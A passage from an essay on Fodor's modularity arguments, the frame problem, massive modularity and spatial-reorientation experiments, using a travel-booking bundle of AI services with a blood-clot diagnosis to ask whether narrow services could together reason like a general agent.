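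The bundle would miss that the diagnosis matters to the booking. The records service will report the diagnosis if somebody asks for it, but the booking service has no field for medical information. Both services would work as designed, and the customer would be booked into a cheap window seat without the diagnosis being considered.

The company could add a field for medical restrictions and a rule that fills it in when the records mention a clot. That would fix this case because someone has already identified the problem. But the customer's new medicine might also require a weekly blood test, so they would need to find a clinic in Portugal during their two-week stay. To notice this, something has to combine the records, the calendar and the booking. The travel insurance the customer bought in January may also require them to report any new illness, which involves a fourth service.

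Fifty services form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A designer who spent an hour on each pair would finish in about 31 working weeks, so a company could do it. But the blood tests matter only to a group of three services, and 50 services form 2⁵⁰ possible groups (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵). Checking them all at one group per second would take 36 million years.

A designer might still succeed despite this number, because most of the groups contain no connection worth knowing about, and a short rule can cover cases that nobody has listed. A calculator adds numbers that its designers never thought of because they gave it a method instead of a table of sums. A designer also doesn't need to link every pair of services. If all 50 wrote their results to one shared store, 50 links would be enough.

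Counting services rather than facts also understates the difficulty. The records and the booking service are a single pair, but a recent operation, an ear infection, a pregnancy or a fear of flying could each affect the flight differently. Even two services could have more connections than anyone could list. The shared store makes the diagnosis available when the customer books the flight, but the system still needs a way to identify it as relevant. The argument therefore depends on whether some manageable method can pick out what is relevant, and the number of combinations can't settle that.

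### The frame problem

AI researchers had already met a version of this difficulty. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which arose when they tried to represent actions in logic. A program has to represent both what an action changes and what it leaves the same, but writing a separate statement for every unchanged fact is impractical. If the customer moves the flight from Thursday to Saturday, their passport number and blood type stay the same, but the hotel booking and the number of tablets to pack may have to change.

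Philosophers widened this into a problem about relevance. When something changes, a reasoner has to decide which beliefs to reconsider. It can't check them all, but it seems to have to look at a belief before it can dismiss it as irrelevant. An encapsulated system avoids the problem because the information it can use is fixed in advance. The booking service can't access the customer's records, so it spends no time on their blood type, but it also misses the clot. With access, it could take the clot into account, but it would need some way to ignore thousands of other entries.

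### The argument of 2000

Fodor's 1983 argument concerns closed parts. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he went further, arguing that computation in Alan Turing's sense probably can't explain general thinking at all. He still considered the computational theory the best available account of the mind, but he thought it was true mainly of modules.

Turing's kind of computation applies rules to symbols according to their form. Fodor calls form a local property because it depends only on a symbol's parts and how they are arranged, just as a word's spelling depends only on its letters and their order. But thinking also responds to properties that aren't local, such as simplicity. Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates your plans badly if you meant to sail to Chicago but not at all if you meant to drive. The thought has the same form in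 both cases, so its form alone doesn't seem to determine how much it complicates a plan. If thinking is sensitive to simplicity, and computation is sensitive only to form, then thinking must involve something besides computation.

Relevance raises the same difficulty. The entry recording the blood clot has the same wording whether the customer plans to fly to Lisbon or spend the evening at home, and nothing in that wording marks it as relevant to flights.

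*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) argues that Fodor confused a constant contribution with a constant effect. The same contribution can have different effects depending on what it is added to. Adding a gram of mass to the Moon hardly changes its size, but adding it to a star on the brink of collapse could change the star's size enormously. In another example, a shape is simpler if it has fewer sides. A small square that fills the corner of a six-sided L-shape turns it into a larger square with four sides, but elsewhere the same small square would add sides. Similarly, a thought could keep its form from one plan to another and still complicate one plan more than the other, because the rules apply to the thought and the plan together.

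This seems right, and it defeats the claim that computation could never be sensitive to simplicity. But it doesn't show that the computation would be practical. A program could take everything a person believes as one huge input and measure how simple it is, but the work could grow very quickly. Checking whether 50 yes-or-no beliefs are consistent takes 2⁵⁰ rows if the program writes out every combination of true and false. There are better methods, but people have far more than 50 beliefs. Ludwig and Schneider treat relevance as a separate problem, and allow that Fodor could fairly point to repeated failures to solve it.

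Others objected to Fodor's picture of computation. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, argues that even simple computation depends on more than the symbols. A system derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B" only if it contains a rule for doing so, so a symbol's effect depends on the system around it. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, replies that he had called the mind a computational system but had not claimed that it has the architecture of a Turing machine, the idea Fodor attacked.

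### Whether one mind works like science

Both arguments assume that people think globally, and in 1983 Fodor defended this mostly by comparing thinking to science. He described scientific discovery as higher thinking "writ large". Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that science is public, involves many people, relies on books and diagrams, and changes over months or centuries, whereas one person's thinking is private, often has no outside support, and takes seconds or minutes. It took a community of scientists to connect the age of the Sun with the history of life, so that example is poor evidence that one person can connect any two facts while booking a flight.

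Wilson adds that Fodor relies partly on standards of good reasoning, such as preferring simple theories and keeping old beliefs unless there is a reason to change them. People often fall short of these standards, even if a rational person ought to follow them, so we can learn little from them about how anyone actually thinks. Wilson also finds it unclear what would count as a global effect. People do judge simplicity, but this doesn't show that they consult everything they believe when they do so.

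So people may rely on shortcuts. They might consider whatever is recent, vivid or closely associated with the matter at hand, and stop as soon as something seems good enough. A customer who thinks this way could easily book the flight and remember the clot only on the way to the airport. Shortcuts would produce such lapses, which a mind that always weighed everything it knew wouldn't have.

Carruthers thinks the need for shortcuts supports modules. A processor that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would face an unmanageable number of combinations, so he concludes that each part of the mind must consult only a limited store of information. This limits what a part consults, not what it can receive. For example, a booking service might accept any sentence as input but consult only a database of fares. The customer could mention the clot, but the service would still have no information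 that clots matter on long flights.

But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a process can be workable with access to everything, as long as it doesn't consult everything. A mind could have open access to its beliefs and search them selectively, just as a reader in a library can take any book from the shelves but read only three.

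Samuels's point weakens Carruthers's case for modules, but it also weakens Fodor's pessimism, since a computer can do a selective search. A more modest claim survives: people sometimes connect facts from unrelated areas without anyone having prepared the connection. This is enough to distinguish them from the booking service, which could never have taken the clot into account, even though the customer might forget it.

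### Whether language models answer Fodor

Fodor was also pessimistic about research. His half-joking "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science" holds that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, judges that 35 years of progress on topics such as decision making and analogy had clearly falsified this prediction. That progress refutes the idea that psychologists would get nowhere with higher thinking, but it doesn't by itself explain how the one relevant fact comes to mind.

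Large language models are a more direct test, because they are computer programs that deal with open-ended questions and aren't assembled from closed services. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. In the standard design, each layer compares the current token with every token before it and gives each comparison a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. The weight of token i is

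wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where s is the score and n is the number of tokens compared.

If someone puts the customer's records, calendar and travel request into one prompt, a diagnosis in the records can affect anything the model then writes about the flight, even if nobody specified a connection between the two. Within that prompt, the model has the open access to information that Fodor said modules lack.

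The vectors also differ from Fodor's symbols because, by the later layers, the vector for a word reflects the text that came before it. "No wind tomorrow" therefore has different vectors after a plan to sail than after a plan to drive. Ludwig and Schneider note that Fodor also rejected a version of the computational theory in which the relevant properties of a representation can depend on its relations to other representations. But every step in a transformer is arithmetic that a Turing machine could carry out, so local steps can evidently add up to a process that is sensitive to context.

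A model that has access to a fact won't necessarily use it. Suppose the diagnosis gets a score of 5 while the model is writing about the flight, and every other token gets 0. The diagnosis then has a weight of 0.94 among 10 other tokens, 0.13 among 1,000, and 0.0015 among 100,000. If the model had learned to give the diagnosis a score of 10, its weight among 1,000 others would be 0.96. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and repeat them over many layers, so they may still use a fact that gets a low weight in one place. The design only provides access to the facts, and the model has to learn from its training which ones to score highly.

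That learning is roughly the manageable method that the designer of 50 services needed. It replaces the list of connections with a general ability to judge relevance, and it takes a feasible amount of computation. Well before ChatGPT, Carruthers wrote that neural networks without local symbols had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns, and that there were principled reasons to think they couldn't explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Language models do both well enough to make those reasons look much weaker as limits on what such networks can do, though this doesn't show that human brains do it the same way.

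The frame problem can still return when choosing what to include in the prompt. A company with years of records for each customer may not want to include them all in every request, so it adds a search step that selects a few documents for the model. If that step works by similarity, like Drexler's matching of tasks to services, it may fail when isotropic reasoning is needed. In the earlier example, the request for a direct flight to Lisbon had a similarity of 0.00 with the medical-records service. A search like that would leave out the diagnosis, and the model would recommend the window seat as confidently as the booking service did. A better search step could ask a language model what kinds of information might matter, but that means using open-ended judgement earlier in the process.

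It is less clear whether language models are Quinean. No step in a transformer obviously measures the simplicity of everything the model has learned. But as Wilson's objection suggests, it isn't clear that anything in a person does this either. A model can also compare the simplicity of two explanations when asked.

Language models count heavily against Fodor's 2000 argument, if it means that no computer program could reason in a way that depends on context. If anything, they support his 1983 argument, because their generality comes from a design in which any part of the input can affect any later part of the output. Fodor's doubt that we could understand general thinking has also held up better than his doubt that computation could produce it. Engineers built these systems without first working out a theory of relevance, and building a system that judges relevance well doesn't show them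 how it does so.

### What carries over to AI services

The argument applies most clearly to a bundle of services with fixed interfaces and separate databases. Adding a fifty-first closed service won't connect the clot to the flight unless its designer had that connection in mind. Otherwise, someone or something with wider access has to make the connection. In a bundle that stays narrow, the customer usually makes it, or perhaps a nurse who happens to ask about travel plans.

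Many AI services now run on language models and exchange ordinary text, so calling each of them a module would be misleading. A booking service that can read any message and has medical knowledge from its training could ask whether the customer has any health problems. Its reasoning would not be encapsulated, even though its task is narrow. Fodor's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a group of such services could not reason generally.

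Fodor's argument also doesn't show that whatever joins the services must have goals. His central systems make plans as well as settle beliefs, but his premises concern only belief. A general model could read the records, the calendar and the booking, report that the clot matters to the flight, and stop. It would need to know that the customer wants to fly, since otherwise the clot wouldn't be relevant, but that goal could come with the request and the model wouldn't have to keep it afterwards. Of the six jobs of a coordination layer, the argument bears directly on combining information, but it doesn't settle who holds the goals.

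In practice, the customer might never ask. Someone who booked the flight before the scan might see no reason to, and a model that only answers questions wouldn't recheck the booking when the diagnosis arrived. The company could have the model compare every new medical entry with the customer's existing plans and send a warning if they conflict. Like the monitor in Drexler's open agency, the system would then have to remember the trip until the day of travel.

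## Theories of a mind made entirely of modules

Fodor thought that modules handle perception and language but not general thinking. Other theorists hold that modules do the general thinking too. The anthropologist Dan Sperber defended this view, called massive modularity, in 1994. He proposed that the whole mind is made of modules, some as small as a single concept. Sperber recalls in *In Defense of Massive Modularity* that even John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist who shared much of the view, warned him against going too far. If massive modularity is true, people are general agents without a general reasoner inside them, and a collection of narrow services might become a general agent in the same way.

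### Why a mind might consist of specialists

Tooby and his colleague Leda Cosmides argue that natural selection would have favoured a mind full of specialised mechanisms, because these solve the problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food, shelter and mates, faster and more reliably than general ones. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, compares the mind with the body, where nobody expects one organ to do the work of both the heart and the liver. He adds that a general learner would have to take its tasks one at a time, which causes delays, or work on many at once, which would require some modular organisation.

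Some of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to see whether someone has broken a rule. In their 2006 paper *Modularity in Cognition*, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban describe a version in which anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People who take the worker's point of view look for employers who withhold pensions, while people who take the employer's look for workers who receive pensions they haven't earned. The rule is the same in both cases, and Barrett and Kurzban treat the difference as evidence of a mechanism specialised for detecting cheats. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who lose the ability to detect cheats seem to have other social difficulties too, which counts against a separate mechanism.

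The evolutionary argument also overlooks that specialised knowledge doesn't require a separate mechanism for each subject. Richard Samuels suggested that a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might solve the same problems just as well. This objection is even stronger for software, since a general model can load instructions for booking flights and then for reading prescriptions.

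People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which suggests that some general mechanism contributes to all of them. Defenders of the modular view can reply that modules may share parts. AI services that all ran on one model would show the same pattern, because they would share its faults and an upgrade to it could improve all of them at once.

Carruthers also argues that evolution, because it builds things gradually, could produce a complex mind only from parts that it could change separately. He takes this argument partly from Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, who in 1962 imagined two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and each time a watchmaker adds one, there is a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. One watchmaker builds the whole watch in one go and succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or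 about 1 in 23,000. The other builds stable units of ten parts and completes each with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so an interruption destroys very little work.

The philosophers Jim Woodward and Fiona Cowie object that many biological traits don't change separately. For example, evolution can't easily alter the number of lungs, because that number depends on the mechanisms that make the body's left and right sides match. Software is closer to Simon's watches, so the argument for modularity works better for a bundle of services than for a brain. But it only explains why engineers would build a bundle in parts, and they could still merge the parts later.

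Carruthers also reasons that if animal minds consist of modules, and human minds evolved from them in small steps, then human minds probably consist of modules too. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, replies that one small step couldn't remove a massively modular organisation but a long series of steps could, and that millions of years of evolution separate humans from other living animals. Similarly, if a company merges two of its AI services this year and another two next year, the bundle could gradually become a single system, even if no single release makes it one.

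Carruthers's remaining argument is that no process could consult everything a person knows in a reasonable time. Samuels's point about selective search weakens this argument. Even if every process in the mind must limit what it consults, it doesn't follow that the processes are modules. A single general reasoner that read no more than thirty pages before answering any question would also meet that requirement.

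These arguments make it plausible that a great deal of thinking relies on specialised mechanisms, but none of them shows that the mind must consist entirely of modules. They also leave unexplained how specialised mechanisms could work together without a general one to direct them.

### The input problem

Fodor argued in 2000 that a mind made only of modules couldn't get information to the right places. The philosopher John Collins, who reviewed Fodor's book, called this "a splendid argument". It goes roughly as follows:

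1. Suppose that one module reasons about triangles and another about squares.
2. Something has to make sure that triangles reach the first module and squares reach the second.
3. If a single device does this, it has to accept both shapes, so it is less specialised than either module.
4. If there are two devices, one that accepts only triangles and one that accepts only squares, then something has to sort the shapes before they reach those devices.
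5. So either the series of sorters never ends, or at some point there is a device less specialised than the modules it serves.

Eyes respond only to light, so nothing has to direct light towards them. It is harder to explain how the right information reaches the modules that supposedly do our thinking, because they deal with things that have no distinctive look or sound. Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, points out that cheating would be nearly impossible if some visible feature always revealed it. He suggests that simple cues could still start some modules. For example, the sight of a face could start the one that works out what others believe and want. He accepts that this won't work for a cheat detector, though he doubts that people have one.

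A bundle of services has the same problem with its router. To divide requests among the calendar, booking and records services, the router has to recognise requests about meetings, flights and medicine, which is a wider range than any one service handles. Drexler's task matching doesn't avoid this, because the component that turns requests into vectors must accept every kind of request. A fixed rule can handle some cases, such as sending every message from the airline's address to the booking service, but a rule like this wouldn't help with the blood clot.

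Accepting a wide range of inputs doesn't require much intelligence, though. A post office sorting machine handles letters on every subject because it reads only the postcodes. Fodor's argument therefore threatens the claim that every part of the mind is a narrow specialist, but it doesn't show that the mind needs a clever sorter. *On the input problem for massive modularity* (2004) argues that massive modularity isn't self-defeating in the way Fodor thought. It accepts that getting inputs to the right process is a real practical problem, but denies that only massive modularity faces it.

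### A pool without a sorter

Fodor assumed that information travels to each module along its own channel, so something has to choose the channel. Barrett answered him by proposing modules that don't need this sorter. His 2005 paper, *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, compares modules to enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule and act only on those that fit their binding sites.

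In a mind that worked this way, perception would put its results into a common pool. Every module would have access to the pool but would act only on items that matched its template. The triangle module, for example, would take triangles from the pool without anything having to deliver them. Each module would then return its result to the pool, where another module could use it. Modules could also tag items, which would change how other modules treated them.

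The model depends on distinguishing what a module can access from what it can process. Barrett and Kurzban borrow Pinker's example of an internet search engine, which can access the whole internet but does only one kind of thing with it. They also use the immune system to show how specialised parts can cope with something new. Immune cells carry an enormous variety of receptors, each fitting only a particular molecular shape, so some will probably fit a germ that none of our ancestors met. Drexler's service-building services would also handle new tasks by making new specialists, but they would make them on request.

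If every module acted on every input that fitted it, however, the pool would soon fill with useless results. Barrett and Kurzban agree with Sperber that modules can't work like this. Even vision depends on what else a person is doing. In a well-known experiment, many people counting the passes in a ball game didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk into the scene. Something must therefore limit which modules act.

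### Competition for resources

Sperber suggests that the limit comes from modules competing for the brain's resources. Many modules may be ready to act at once, but the brain can't run them all. Which ones run depends partly on which information is most active or prominent at the time.

In his example, he wakes up and sees a wet street. Normally he would infer that it had rained. But if the city washes the street on the first of every month, and today is the first, that fact may become salient, and then he won't infer rain. Each inference is a simple local step. The mind as a whole responds to context because context affects which steps get resources, even though no part has searched everything he knows.

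Sperber admits that salience is a crude guide. He prefers relevance, a measure he developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. Information is more relevant the more it changes what a person thinks and the less effort it takes to process. He hopes that using relevance would also favour simple conclusions and the beliefs a person already has, which Fodor thought ordinary computation couldn't do. He offers the idea as a line of research rather than a worked-out theory.

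An ambiguous message shows how the two models differ. The customer has a meeting on Thursday morning and the flight to Lisbon that evening. The doctor has just sent a letter advising them to wait a few more days before flying. The customer reads it and sends the bundle the message "Cancel Thursday", meaning the flight.

In the enzyme model, this message goes into the pool. The calendar service accepts any instruction that mentions a day, and the booking service accepts any cancellation for a day on which the customer has a ticket. The message fits both templates, so both services act, and the customer loses the meeting as well as the flight. To prevent this, a service that reads doctors' letters could tag the flight as doubtful, and the calendar service could ignore any cancellation that might refer to something with that tag. But this works only if a designer has already thought of the connection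 between doctors' letters and flights. A designer who knows nothing about medicine could instead add a small service that picks up any message two others have claimed and prompts the customer to clarify it.

In the competition model, both services are ready to act but only one gets computing time. The doctor's letter has made the flight salient, so the booking service wins and cancels the flight. If the organiser of the meeting had written instead, the calendar service would have won. The bundle would respond correctly in both cases, although neither service had processed the context.

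Salience can also mislead. If the customer wanted to cancel the meeting but had just opened an advertisement for cheap fares, the bundle might choose the booking service, which would cancel a nonrefundable ticket. Relevance might work better because it takes the effects of information into account, but the bundle would have to estimate those effects before processing the information. Sperber doesn't explain how a brain would do this. A designer could require confirmation before any expensive or irreversible action, which would prevent the worst mistakes without solving the general problem.

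### How much "module" still means

These models work partly because "module" means something different in them than it does in Fodor's work. For Barrett and Kurzban, a module is functionally specialised: evolution shaped it for a particular job, and it accepts only inputs in a suitable form. It may be slow and may draw on information from all over the mind. They even count a mechanism that could reason from any "if–then" statement as specialised, because it accepts only statements of that form.

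Carruthers keeps a weaker kind of encapsulation, which he calls wide-scope, in contrast to Fodor's narrow-scope kind. A module with wide-scope encapsulation can use some outside information but not all of it. Suppose the booking service can send the records service three queries about each customer. Any entry in the records could affect a booking if a query retrieved it, but the booking service could never retrieve all the entries at once. The booking service is still encapsulated in this sense, but it could get the information about the clot if it had some way to choose the right three queries.

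Fodor had worried that if a module is just a mechanism with its own function, then every box in a psychologist's diagram is a module. Wilson compares Carruthers's version to Claytons, a non-alcoholic drink advertised in 1980s Australia as the drink to have when you weren't having a drink. Part of his objection is to how Carruthers argues. Carruthers drops several of Fodor's criteria because some mental processes might not meet them, and Wilson thinks the same reasoning would eventually remove every criterion. Beaulac (2014), in *Back to the Fodor-modules*, adds that a broad label gives less information, just as a chemist learns less from hearing that a substance is a non-metal than from hearing that it is oxygen.

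Defenders have several answers. Sperber would count a mechanism as a module only if it is plausibly a separate adaptation with its own evolutionary history, which rules out divisions that psychologists make for convenience. Carruthers replies that even the claim that the mind consists of separable working parts could be false. For example, it might be impossible to lose your memories of your own life while the rest of your mind continues to work. Barrett and Kurzban think it isn't useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular. They would rather researchers worked out what each mechanism is for and used this to predict which inputs should affect it.

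Barrett and Kurzban's answer defends the research well, but it concedes much of Wilson's point. The interesting claims are about particular mechanisms, such as one for detecting cheats, and the claim that the whole mind is modular adds little to them. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, asks whether the thesis describes what the mind is made of or is a method for discovering its parts. The thesis looks stronger as a method. Some of the argument may also be a misunderstanding, since one side often uses "modularity" to mean specialisation and the other uses it to mean encapsulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that most defenders also require each module to have a restricted subject, so some disagreement remains.

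"Narrow" can change its meaning in the same way when people describe AI services. A booking service that receives only cities, dates and a price limit is narrow. A service that reads all the customer's messages and medical records but uses them only to book flights is also narrow, in a sense. The second is much more useful and could have noticed the clot, but it also has far more information to misuse. Limited access to information is one of the main reasons separate services seem safe, and defenders of massive modularity had to relax those limits to explain how people think flexibly. Even if they are right that a general agent can consist of specialised parts, that is no reason to think a bundle of services is safe when each is narrow only in having one job.

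### Does the coordination layer have to be intelligent?

Barrett's and Sperber's theories don't need a central reasoner, but both add something that connects the modules. In Barrett's theory, a common pool routes information and lets one module build on another's results. In Sperber's, competition settles conflicts over resources. A collection of separate services would have neither form of coordination until somebody built it or it developed in some other way.

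Such a layer can be very simple when the form of an input shows where it belongs, but sorting inputs by meaning is harder. If the customer's sister writes "We've called it off", the flight is probably no longer needed, but the message doesn't mention a flight, a date or even a wedding. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) makes a similar objection to Barrett's model, arguing that it responds to the form of information and not to its meaning, and that it avoids Fodor's regress only with a serious drawback.

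Barrett and Kurzban would answer that brains, too, can only respond to form. Language models strengthen this reply because they also process only patterns of symbols, and they would probably understand the sister's message given the earlier correspondence. But a booking service whose template was a language model could recognise the importance of almost any message. Although its job would still be narrow, the part that decided when to act would be about as general as a central router.

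A company might also build an intelligent coordinator to save money, even though the bundle could work without one. Suppose 50 services share a pool that receives 200 messages a day. If each service checks every message, they make 10,000 checks a day, compared with 200 for a central router. Keyword checks cost almost nothing, so the difference wouldn't matter. But if each check required a language model to think carefully about what a message implied, the company would save a lot of money by having one capable model read each message once and pass it on.

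Planning may require less intelligence than routing. Carruthers describes a very simple module for practical reasoning. It takes the strongest current desire and looks for a belief about what would satisfy it. If that is something the animal can do immediately, the animal does it. Otherwise, the module looks for a way to bring it about, and keeps working backwards until it finds something the animal can do now. If it reaches a fixed number of steps without finding one, it moves on to the next strongest desire. The module can take in any belief, but it can only link beliefs together. Carruthers stresses that human planning is much more flexible.

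A company could add a planner like this to the travel bundle. Given the goal of getting the customer to the wedding, the planner would find that a Saturday flight would achieve this, that buying a ticket would secure the flight, and that the booking service can buy one. The specialised services would supply all the knowledge. If the goal stayed in the common pool until June, the planner would return to it whenever the airline cancelled a flight. The bundle would then pursue a goal for months, even though its planner was simple and every other service stopped once it had delivered its result.

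## What joins the parts of the human mind

Barrett and Sperber described how modules could work together without a central reasoner, but they argued mostly from what such a mind would need. Other psychologists have looked for the joining mechanism in experiments. The best-known experiments test how disoriented rats, children and adults find something hidden. The early results suggested that a mind can have two pieces of information and fail to combine them, and that human adults use language to combine them.

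### Lost in a rectangular room

In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them, and put them in an identical box to look for the food again. If the food was in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner had the same arrangement, so the shape of the box could only narrow the search to two corners. Each corner also had its own smell and pattern, so a rat that used those cues as well could have gone straight to the food.

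Cheng's rats chose one of the two corners with the right shape about 80% of the time, but they went to the wrong one about as often as the correct one. *Two Fields Are Better Than One* (Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe, 2013) gives the example of a rat that had been eating in a corner that smelled of peppermint and then went just as often to the opposite corner, which smelled of liquorice. Each experiment used only three rats, but other researchers got the same result after disorienting rats more thoroughly. Rats use smells and colours for other tasks, so Cheng concluded that they reorient with an encapsulated "geometric module" that can't use this information. Such a module might help wild animals, because snow and new scents change the look and smell of a place more often than its shape changes. But Cheng found the effect only when the food moved to a different corner on each trial. When it stayed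 in one corner, the rats gradually learned to use the other cues.

Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, tried a similar task with 16 children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child watched a parent hide a toy in a corner of a room measuring about 4 by 6 feet. The parent then covered the child's eyes, turned the child round at least four times, and let the child search. The room was either all white or had one bright blue short wall. Sixteen university students did a version of the task in the same room. Twyman and colleagues give the share of searches at each corner:

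| Group and room | Correct corner | Opposite corner | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, all white | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Children, one blue wall | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Adults, all white | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Adults, one blue wall | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The blue wall gave the adults almost all the information they needed, but it didn't help the children at all, even though the experimenter had tapped on it until they looked. When Hermer and Spelke asked 12 of the adults how they had decided, all of them mentioned the wall's colour. In the white room, only one mentioned the room's shape without prompting, and many thought they had guessed at random, although they had almost always chosen a corner with the right shape. Adults therefore seem to have the same geometric process as the children, mostly without being aware of it, and something else that lets them add the colour.

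### Adults who were busy talking

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tried to identify that addition by occupying it with another task. They had 16 students do the blue-wall task while repeating aloud a recording of newspaper articles (shadowing). Much like rats and toddlers, the students still chose corners with the right shape but no longer favoured the one at the correctly coloured end of the room. Without the recording, the same students used the blue wall easily.

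Shadowing is tiring, so it might have disrupted any difficult task. To check, the experimenters had another 16 students clap back a constantly changing rhythm. These students did worse than when they had nothing else to do, but they still found the correct corner much more often than the opposite one. The comparison depends on clapping being at least as demanding as repeating speech. The experimenters tested this on a visual search task and found no significant difference, but five students per group is too few to show that the tasks were equally hard.

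The students might also have failed to notice the blue wall while they were talking. To rule this out, the experimenters hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white wall opposite, moved both walls out of the room, and asked 12 shadowing students to find it. About 92% chose the wall of the right colour. But when the object was in a corner to the left or right of a wall, 16 other shadowing students remembered the side but chose the colour no better than chance, so they had both pieces of information but couldn't combine the side with the colour.

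Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues proposed that language combines the mind's separate systems. Words can refer to things of any kind, and grammar joins words regardless of subject, so "left of the blue wall" can connect a direction with a colour even if no other mental system does. Fodor had argued that people can't learn a phrase unless they can already think what it means. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues replied that a child could learn "left" from the geometric system and "blue" from the system for colours, then use grammar to form a combination that neither system could represent. Children's development also seemed to fit the proposal, since 5- to 7-year-olds who used "left" and "right" in their own speech tended to succeed at the task, while age, vocabulary size and non-verbal intelligence didn't predict success.

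### Carruthers's mechanism

Carruthers uses these experiments in *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought* to explain how a mind made largely of modules could think about anything. Suppose one module produces the thought that the toy is near a long wall, and another produces the thought that it is near the blue wall. The language module turns each thought into a sentence. If both sentences refer to the same wall, it can merge them into "The toy is near the long blue wall." The simple planning module described earlier can't join two beliefs, but it can take in this combined one.

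Carruthers claims that language joins the outputs of the modules that form beliefs and desires, before those outputs reach the planning module. He doesn't think that all combining needs language. Vision, for example, puts shapes and positions together without it.

The language module can also send its results back to the other modules, because it both produces and understands sentences. People can say something silently to themselves and process it as if they had heard it. Each module draws conclusions from whatever it can use in the sentence, and the language module can express these in a new sentence that starts another cycle. A process that Carruthers calls the supposer adds new ideas by turning weak associations into sentences. For example, a child sees a banana, notices that it is shaped like a telephone, and supposes that it is one. The modules then work out what would follow, such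 as being able to call grandma on it.

He also hopes that these cycles can do the global reasoning that Fodor thought modules couldn't. When other people tell us something, we already judge whether it is simple, relevant and consistent with what we believe. If we apply the same standards to our inner speech, we will tend to prefer simple explanations that fit our other beliefs, without needing a separate reasoner to examine all our beliefs.

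In the travel bundle, the records service could report that the customer has a blood clot, and the booking service could report that the customer has a long flight. A language service could merge the two reports, because both are about the customer, and send the result to every other service. A service with medical knowledge could then warn of the danger. But the language service could just as easily merge the flight with the customer's blood type, because grammar doesn't show which combinations matter. Carruthers's mechanism explains how two thoughts can combine much better than it explains how a mind selects which thoughts to combine.

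Carruthers thinks that language evolved for communication and came to combine the outputs of modules as a by-product. If he is right, a common language that a company gave its services for exchanging bookings could similarly end up coordinating them. But Carruthers also thinks that our ancestors could make flexible plans before they had language, by using beliefs from different modules at different steps. On his account, language made existing agents more general. Adding a common language to a bundle of services without goals would also make the bundle more general, but wouldn't by itself give it any goals.

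### Evidence against the language hypothesis

Many animals without anything like human language can use both kinds of cue. Twyman and colleagues list chickens, pigeons, monkeys, fish, mice and ants. Defenders of the hypothesis replied that animals in these studies usually get a lot of training, whereas adult humans combine the cues right away. That is reasonable, and Twyman and colleagues accept that animal studies can't settle the question. But the animals show that a brain can learn to connect shape and colour without words.

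The results with young children are more damaging. When researchers repeated the task in a room of 8 by 12 feet, with four times the floor area, toddlers used the coloured wall. Cheng and Newcombe's *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* reports another study, in which 4-year-olds in a small room chose the correct corner 35% of the time and the opposite one 41%. In a larger room, the figures were 57% and 23%. A larger room doesn't improve children's language, so language can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a distant wall is a better guide to direction, because its bearing changes less as a person moves.

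Practice also helps. Children aged 4 and 5 began to use a coloured wall in the small rectangular room after as few as four trials in a triangular room where only the wall colours were useful. Nardini (2008) found that even children aged 18 to 24 months used wall colours when the experiment's design no longer favoured solutions based on shape.

Lee (2006) defended the geometric module by arguing that two separate processes could produce these successes. A child might use the shape of the room to get their bearings and then head for a corner that looks right, treating the colour as a marker and not as a guide to direction. Lee's experiment used a circular space, whose shape could not help the children get their bearings, with one red container and two identical blue ones. The children nearly always found an object hidden in the red container. When it was in a blue one, they chose between the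 two blue containers at random, although they could have used the position of the red one to work out which was correct.

But the red container was small and movable, and the children had seen the experimenter move the containers, so they had little reason to trust it as a guide to direction. In a later study, Newcombe and her colleagues put 3-year-olds in an eight-sided room with one red wall. The hiding place was a corner between white walls that looked exactly like two other corners, so the children could identify it only by its position relative to the red wall. They chose it 35% of the time and each of the two lookalikes about 13%. The children often chose wrongly, but their preference for the correct corner is hard to explain if they used colour only as a marker.

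Later studies also weakened the finding with adults. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, noticed that the original instructions told students only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. With the same vague instructions, 19 students found the correct corner on 83% of trials in silence and 67% while shadowing, which was still far better than the toddlers. Another 19 students, who got clear instructions and one practice trial, scored 94% in silence and 87% while shadowing, a difference that wasn't significant. Ratliff and Newcombe also varied the order of the trials for this second group, so clearer instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

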